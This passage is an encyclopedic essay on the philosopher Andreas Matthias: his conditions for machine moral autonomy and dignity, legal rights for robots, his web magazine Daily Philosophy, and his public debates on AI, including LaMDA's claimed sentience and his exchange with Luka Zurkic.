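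Matthias compares this to a car rolling downhill. As long as it rolls straight, the driver cannot be sure that the steering works. She finds out by turning the wheel, even if the car then swerves dangerously. The driver knows that she turned the wheel, but a bystander sees only a swerve, which a pothole could also have caused. A refusal is ambiguous evidence in the same way, because somebody may have programmed it. Matthias requires the refusal to be reasoned, but an observer then needs some way to tell whether the reasons are the machine's own.

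For Matthias, a disagreement counts as dissent only if it comes from different values rather than different information or a mistake. A self-driving car may judge a situation differently from its driver because its sensors pick up something the driver has missed. If both had the same information and made no mistakes, they would agree, because the car uses the values its designers gave it. Matthias contrasts this with two soldiers who see the same person across a battlefield. They agree that the person is an enemy combatant, and they obey the same laws of war and rules of engagement. They may still disagree about whether to shoot, because they differ about fairness, religion or the justice of the war. A war robot would be morally autonomous only if it could refuse an order for such reasons, even if it never did.

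Moral autonomy may not be enough for dignity, however. Matthias adopts a reading of Kant on which people keep their dignity only if they act morally, and even a lie destroys it. A machine could then prove its autonomy through a wrongful refusal, but lose its claim to dignity by that same act. Very few people would have dignity on this reading either, which is a good reason to doubt it.

He also thinks dignity requires individuality. A nameless sheep in a herd of a thousand has a price because another sheep can replace it, whereas a pet sheep with a name and a history is irreplaceable to its owner. Factories build machines from identical parts, and connected cars share what they learn, so each car becomes almost a clone of the others. Even a conscious, morally autonomous robot might have only a price if thousands of identical copies existed.

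This appears to reverse Kant's argument. For Kant, people are irreplaceable because they have dignity, and they have dignity because they are autonomous. If someone made a perfect copy of a person, the original would still have dignity. Matthias himself says that, in Kant's view, uniqueness alone does not give people dignity. Copies of a machine that keeps learning would also become different once they had different experiences, and a robot dog that has a name and has spent ten years with one family has as good a claim to individuality as the pet sheep.

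Matthias sets four conditions for an autonomous artefact:

1. Its moral deliberation happens in a part that one can identify, and that part is an individual, such as a neural network whose training has made it substantially different from others of its type.
2. Outside factors do not force the decision. At some point the machine itself decides, using the available facts and values that it has formed and adopted for itself.
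3. The decision does not come from a central computer that controls many bodies. If it does, only the central computer could perhaps be autonomous.
4. The machine is not under the control of several processing units, since none of them would then be solely responsible for what it does.

The fourth condition is hard to apply fairly. Human decisions also involve many parts of the brain, and nobody concludes from this that a person is not an individual. The condition would also deny dignity to the joint agents of his 2016 paper, which by definition combine several sources of computation, even though they might share responsibility.

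In 2012 Matthias distinguished more sharply between people and machines than he did later. He used Heidegger's account of tools to argue that a machine works only within purposes that others have set, while human beings set their own. In 2020 he criticised the philosopher Philipp Balzer and two colleagues for denying dignity to machines for much the same reason. He pointed out that goats engineered to produce spider silk in their milk also exist for human purposes, and that a learning robot may come to pursue its own goals.

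### Trained refusals and human upbringing

A language model that refuses to tell a user how to make a poison, and gives reasons, is still obeying the developer that trained it to refuse such requests, so its refusal does not pass the dissent test. A better test would be whether it refuses to do something the developer trained it to do. Even then, one would have to rule out a misunderstanding or a fault in the training, just as the two soldiers must agree on the facts before their disagreement counts as moral. The model's stated reasons would not settle the matter, because it has learned from human writing how people justify a refusal.

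Such a model would also have difficulty meeting the conditions about individuality. Many identical copies can run at once on distant servers, and a robot that received its decisions from one copy would only be carrying out those decisions. At most, the model behind all the copies might qualify.

Human upbringing raises a similar difficulty. Parents praise and punish children until they refuse to steal, and a soldier who refuses on religious grounds to shoot may have learned the religion at home. If values that come from training can never be an agent's own, then humans do not have values of their own either. Matthias avoids this result by saying that an agent can be free even if one can name the causes of its decision. His second condition requires the agent to have formed and adopted its values for itself. People can do this by examining what their parents taught them, keeping some of it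 and rejecting the rest.

But then training alone cannot disqualify a machine. A program that can only apply fixed rules would still fail, as Matthias says. A language model that could examine the values from its training, reject some for good reasons and act on the result would be much closer to a child who has grown up. Matthias counts decisions that follow from learned patterns as predetermined, just like coded ones, which is hard to reconcile with his more generous treatment of humans.

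### Rights without moral autonomy

Matthias can consistently propose legal rights for machines while denying that they are moral agents. He says in the dignity paper that Kantian dignity would be a sufficient reason to grant a machine some human-like rights, but not a necessary one. His earlier proposal grants rights for a different purpose, which is to let a machine take part in civil law so that it can pay for damage. Companies already do this without having a conscience.

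Matthias uses "autonomy" in two senses, which makes his position look less consistent than it is. In the legal proposal, a machine is autonomous if it acts and decides without supervision, while in the dignity paper it must choose its own moral rules. A chess computer meets the first standard but falls far short of the second. Auer complains that the debate about legal status confuses the two, so that mere unpredictability sounds like moral freedom. This complaint applies to Matthias only where he suggests that the machine is responsible in more than a legal sense. His proposal doesn't change the question of blame, since a machine without moral autonomy cannot be guilty even if it can pay a victim.

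According to Forster and Rieder, the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny tied legal personality to free will and therefore to human beings, which would exclude machines. Modern law has moved away from this view. Germany's Constitutional Court accepts that foundations can hold basic rights, although a foundation is essentially a stock of assets with no members. Forster and Rieder conclude that the German constitution would allow limited legal status for robots, but they want the law to keep a clear line between human beings and machines. Full legal capacity would blur that line and raise odd questions, such as whether a robot may marry or inherit. These questions do not arise for the insured car that Matthias described in 2012.

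## Daily Philosophy and his public views on technology

Daily Philosophy is a web magazine that Matthias founded and edits. It publishes introductions to philosophers and their ideas, guest articles, interviews and book reviews, and much of its content applies philosophy to everyday problems. Its courses page lists 2017 as its starting year, while Lingnan University's catalogue entry, *Daily Philosophy (Journal)*, lists 2018. The site began as a small private blog, which may explain the difference. In about 2022 Matthias said he had been posting a new article every two or three days for two years, so the site probably became a regular magazine only around 2020.

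### How Matthias runs the magazine

Miguel Angel, the founder of the Spanish philosophy site Filosofia en la Red, interviewed Matthias about his work on Daily Philosophy and first published the interview on his own site. By then dozens of authors, most of them philosophy professors, had written for the magazine without pay. Matthias explained that academics live on a university salary and usually write for journals for free. He said that many older academics no longer have to publish for their careers and would like to reach the public, but have few ways to do so.

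Daily Philosophy's listed contributors and interviewees include the philosophers David E. Cooper and Michael Hauskeller, the scholar of Islamic law Wael Hallaq, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who writes about the dangers of AI. Matthias refuses articles from advertisers and hired "content writers", but the site sells advertising space and premium subscriptions.

Matthias had been a professional webmaster and programmer, and he automates nearly everything. Scripts on a Linux machine turn his articles into plain web pages, which leave hackers little to attack. Other scripts turn the same articles into book chapters and a magazine for Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. He never formats anything by hand, and he needs about four hours to put together an issue of the magazine.

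In the interview he reported around 20,000 page views a month from about 10,000 readers, and a later note in the text puts the page views at 35,000. Both figures are his own and date from about 2022. He found the growth "incredibly slow" compared with new sites about cars or cooking, but consoled himself that his readers would fill a stadium. On the courses page he claims tens of thousands of readers a month. At the same two page views per reader, 35,000 page views would mean about 17,500 readers, so that claim is generous unless the audience has grown since.

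Daily Philosophy was still active in November 2026, when its front page had guest articles, a series called "Human-Made Art of the Week", and unsigned reference entries on subjects such as Nietzsche and the Vedas. The magazine also has a weekly newsletter, with 396 issues listed in the directory Reletter.

### The guides to happiness and the podcast

The three guides to happiness are on the same subject as a year-long series on the site, in which Matthias tried out one classic theory every two months. He thinks that people look for happiness in shopping and careers because these benefit somebody else, and that older philosophers had better advice.

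*Live Happier with Aristotle*, which is partly a workbook, helps readers apply Aristotle's idea that a happy life depends on virtue and meaning. *The Happier Society* moves from the individual to the society that shapes what people want, drawing on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and the Frankfurt School, a group of German social critics. *The Simpler Life* looks at Epicurus, hermits and Daoism for ways to live well with less. Matthias spoke of five books, but Lingnan University lists only these three. The site prints praise for the books from Cooper, Hauskeller and the philosopher Luis de Miranda, all of whom have contributed to the magazine or given it interviews.

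The podcast, *Accented Philosophy*, began in 2021. Matthias and the philosopher Ezechiel Thibaud discussed the ideas behind topics in the news, such as the ethics of the Olympics, discrimination by looks and "quiet quitting" (doing no more at work than the job requires). Later episodes (33 to 38) are "Lunchtime Thoughts", short talks that apply Aristotle's ideas to matters such as adversity, selfishness and the balance between work and family.

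### Why he writes for the public

Matthias thinks careerists have taken over much of academic philosophy. It puzzles him that philosophers can debate Gettier problems, which concern the definition of knowledge, while the climate is collapsing and species are dying out. Hundreds of thousands of journal articles have a single citation or none, which he considers a waste of valuable work. He doesn't much care what a Kant specialist thinks of an article that applies Kant to ordinary life. All he wants is for a reader to write that a book helped them through a difficult moment.

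He also has a political reason. He argues that people already know that fossil fuels heat the planet but nobody is willing to give anything up, and that philosophy could show voters other ways to live that would make them happier. This is a lot to expect of a magazine whose readers were already interested in philosophy. His own career also counts against his low opinion of journals, since he became known through a journal paper.

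### Machines as tools

Matthias was discussing robots in the media well before most of this. Besides the January 2017 interview, he joined a round table that year on RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, according to Lingnan University's *Media coverage*. The announcement of his 2020 online lecture, "Dark AI", mentioned the use of AI in lending, sentencing and surgery before turning to its misuse by criminals.

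The lecture's subject is only loosely related to the responsibility gap, because a criminal who uses AI is to blame in the ordinary way. It fits better with a view he expressed in the interview, that people are evil and machines are tools that magnify both their greatness and their evil. On this view, guns and cars do no damage without shooters and drivers. But he immediately called this "too easy", because city planners build places that nobody can cross without a car, and poor, violent neighbourhoods produce more crime. He added that taking the tool away sometimes helps.

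Daily Philosophy's *What is Luddism?* is more critical of comparing technology to tools. The article is unsigned but probably by Matthias, since the site usually names its guest authors. It says that cars and the internet have changed society so much that they make people into their tools. It also rejects the idea that technology is neutral and only needs good control, because a factory owner or dictator may use that control in ways that harm workers and citizens.

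Even so, the article does not recommend giving up technology. Industrial farming, hygiene and antibiotics have largely ended the famines and plagues of earlier centuries. The inventors of the car also could not have foreseen its effects on cities and the climate, so a Luddite could not reliably identify harmful inventions in time. The article draws much of this discussion from a 2002 paper by Jeremy Petch.

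### Nobody who has to respond

In the interview, Matthias joked that a takeover by machines might be the lesser evil, and then said it had already happened. He gave the example of a bank customer who calls with a problem and reaches an underpaid call-centre worker with no authority to fix anything important. The people who caused the problem, through bugs, greed or bad intentions, are out of reach at headquarters. He also said that Amazon or Google can ruin someone's life by closing an account, and that there is nobody to talk to about it. He took the word "responsible" literally, as having to respond, and said that "no one responds any more."

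The bank customer's problem sounds like the one in the 2004 paper, but that one came from how machines learn. A telephone menu learns nothing, and Matthias himself says there is no need to blame AI for this problem. Somebody wrote the faulty program, and somebody decided that the helpline staff should have no power. It would be fair to blame these people if the customer could find out who they were, so this is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. It is closer to the accountability gaps described by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, since the customer lacks an explanation.

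The two problems also have different remedies. A bank could let its staff correct mistakes, or a law could require the bank to name a person who must answer complaints, but neither would establish who is to blame when the learning lift strands the executive. The problems can also occur together. If a company uses a learning system to close accounts, nobody may have been able to foresee a particular closure, but a customer who cannot reach anyone at the company has no way to check whether that is true.

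An example in the article on Luddism connects the two problems. A village baker plans, bakes and sells his own bread, so he has to answer for it when it is bad and can be proud of it when it is good. An employee who makes one part of a complex product, following somebody else's instructions, is not responsible for the whole and gets no such satisfaction. As in Matthias's 2004 argument, people lose responsibility when they lose control, but here the cause is the division of labour rather than machine learning. The example is convincing for the single employee. It is less convincing for managers, who according to the article may have no say either if market analysis determines the product, because they chose to follow the analysis.

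### Regulation and revolution

Matthias welcomes the new interest in robot ethics but complains that many who write about it know nothing about robots or ethics. He also thinks the field has become "too much talk and too much theory" while companies and politicians use the technology to control people. He wants laws against surveillance, regulation of AI and social media, and much stricter rules for mobile phones, if society keeps them at all. He does not say in the interview what the rules for AI should be, though in 2012 he called for an international ban on autonomous weapons.

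Matthias also does not think regulation is enough. He thinks some companies, such as Shell and Monsanto, should cease to exist. He would like a modern kind of Marxism and a revolutionary movement, because he doubts that the means the ruling classes allow can bring real change. This doubt fits poorly with his call for regulation, since existing governments would have to pass the laws. One could want regulation now and a different society later, but he does not say how the first would lead to the second. He admits that he is "not much of a revolutionary" and that he hates himself for driving a car.

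### Whether a chatbot can be a person

In June 2022 Google suspended an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had claimed publicly that the company's language program LaMDA was sentient. Daily Philosophy published *When Is an AI System Sentient?* a few days later. The article is unsigned, but its author calls himself Andy, which is what Hauskeller calls Matthias when praising the books.

Matthias separates the question of whether LaMDA thinks from the questions of whether it feels, is a person or can claim rights. He argues that if thinking means handling symbols to reach a goal, both LaMDA and a chess computer think. He does not treat LaMDA's description of happiness as a warm glow as evidence of feeling, since anyone can write that sentence on a piece of paper. He compares the program to an actor who plays a sad man convincingly without the beliefs and circumstances that would make the sadness real.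 LaMDA, he says, lacks the internal mechanisms that would make its feelings real.

Matthias is right that a transcript cannot show whether LaMDA has feelings, so his argument that it has none relies on its lack of a body. He asks whether it has temperature sensors or a circulating fluid. These would matter for literal warmth, but they matter less on the functionalist theory he uses, which defines a mental state by its relations to other states and to the world, whatever the thing is made of.

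Matthias sees personhood, by contrast, as a status that society grants, as it does to companies. He therefore asks whether people *should* treat LaMDA as a person. Being open to the idea could spare future machines the kind of injustice that slaves suffered. But he worries that if society gives dignity to animals and machines, it may end up treating humans more like them. He offers no evidence for this guess about how people would behave.

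### The exchange with Luka Zurkic

Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines* consists of an essay by Luka Zurkic, a reply by Matthias and a short final comment by Zurkic. It is undated, but Zurkic starts from an October 2024 essay by the philosopher Alva Noë, and the magazine's *AI and technology* list, which puts the newest articles first, places the exchange before February 2026. Matthias's reply may date from 2025 and seems to be his most recent signed work on AI. The magazine's later articles on AI are by guests. Zurkic wrote the February 2026 article on the limits of AI, and in October 2026 Raveesh Gupta wrote about chatbots that agree with their users too readily.

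Zurkic argues that machines cannot think, feel or experience anything. In his view, human intelligence depends on having a body, and a language model has neither a body nor needs of its own. It is a tool, like a pencil or a calculator, that does what people instruct it to do, and any intelligence involved belongs to its makers and users. He concludes that nobody can manufacture a copy of the human mind, so the fear of thinking machines has no basis.

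Matthias replies that Zurkic repeats this claim without giving much evidence for it. He asked Microsoft's Copilot how bright red bedroom walls would feel and affect his sleep. Copilot has never slept, but it gave a sensible answer because it had learned about bodies from what people have written about them. Matthias grants that this is not genuine understanding, but says a simulation that stands up to examination is as good in practice, since we don't check whether the people we talk to have real experiences either.

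That argument is hard to reconcile with his article on LaMDA. If convincing behaviour is enough in the coffee shop, it is unclear why LaMDA's convincing talk of sadness should not matter. He could answer that a simulation is enough to do a job but not to deserve kindness. A program can take a translator's work whether or not it understands the text, but it cannot suffer if it feels nothing.

His reply is stronger on fear. He points out that people fear atomic bombs, which are not copies of minds either. Weavers lost their work to looms that made worse but good enough cloth, and Matthias expects the same for artists, translators and office workers. He had seen something similar in philosophy when he tried the text generator Jasper on Kant's ethics and judged that its output could pass for an undergraduate paper. Philosophy News excerpted the experiment. He also fears that AI will flood the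 market for music and that officials will use it to make decisions about people without considering their needs.

Zurkic had found it reassuring that machines depend on instructions. Matthias replies that Hitler's armies did too. He thinks that if robots become dangerous, it will probably be because they carry out a dictator's will without ever refusing. He had also raised this worry about the lack of dissent in Arkin's war robots. This is a good reply to Zurkic, though it does not show that machines with their own goals would be safer. In his final comment, Zurkic no longer calls the fear baseless. He warns that AI could become "a weapon of control and oppression" and says people share a duty to prevent that.
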